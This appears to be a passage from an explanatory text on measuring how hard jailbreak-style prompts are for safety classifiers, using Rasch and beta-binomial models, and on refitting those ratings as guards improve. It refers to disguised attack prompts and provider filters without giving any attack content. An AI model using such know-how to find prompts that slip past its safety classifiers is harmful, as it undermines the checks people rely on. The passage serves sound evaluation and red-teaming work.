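The difficulty targets matter because a test whose prompts are all easy or all hard can compare only some of the guards. In the Rasch model, two weak guards with abilities of −3 and −2 and two strong ones with abilities of 2 and 3 would catch these shares of prompts:

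| Difficulty of the prompts | Two weak guards | Two strong guards |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 38% and 62% | 98.9% and 99.6% |
| 2.5 | 0.4% and 1.1% | 38% and 62% |

The easy prompts separate the weak guards and the hard ones separate the strong guards. A test with both can compare all four.

The selection effect makes the real spread in difficulty narrower than planned. If an evaluator fills her easy group with prompts that all five guards caught and her hard group with prompts that all five missed, the miss rates appear to be 0% and 100%. In the beta-binomial example, new guards would miss about 11% of the easy group and 67% of the hard group. She should set the targets using the shrunk estimates or check the groups with a second panel.

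### Refitting as classifiers improve

With a bank of calibrated prompts, evaluators don't have to recalibrate for each new model. But such banks become less useful as developers train models to resist known attacks, according to a discussion question in Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter. Whether the old calibration still holds depends on how the models improve.

If new guards are better by the same amount on every prompt, their abilities in the Rasch model rise and the difficulties stay the same. The old miss rates will be too high, but the order of the prompts will still be right. If the guards improve much more on some prompts than on others, the difficulties have to change too.

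Suppose a new guard has an ability of 1, so it misses 27% of ordinary prompts with a difficulty of 0. Its developers also trained it on one well-known disguise, and it misses only 5% of the prompts in that disguise that were previously rated 0. An evaluator who tested it only on those prompts and kept the old difficulties would estimate its ability at 2.9 instead of 1. For guards like this one, the disguised prompts now have a difficulty of about −1.9.

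Qwen3Guard was much less accurate on Young's new prompts than on public ones. This could reflect this kind of uneven improvement, although the new prompts may also have been harder. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an update of the AIR-Bench safety benchmark, found its new prompts harder on average than the 2024 ones, especially for chatbots that comply more readily. Two models got perfect scores only because their providers' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Changing such a filter could therefore change a prompt's difficulty even if the model stays the same.

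To refit the ratings, an evaluator can run some of the old prompts and old guards alongside new ones. The shared prompts and guards put the old and new ratings on one scale, as long as she leaves out shared prompts whose difficulty has changed relative to the rest. When testing strong guards, she can drop most of the prompts that every current guard catches, but she should keep a few to check that later versions still catch them.

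Replacing every prompt in a benchmark may not change the ranking of models much. When Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark without any of its original prompts, the order changed for only four of the 45 pairs of models. The new prompts still need their own difficulty ratings, and the evaluator should publish those ratings with the date and the versions of the guards used to produce them.
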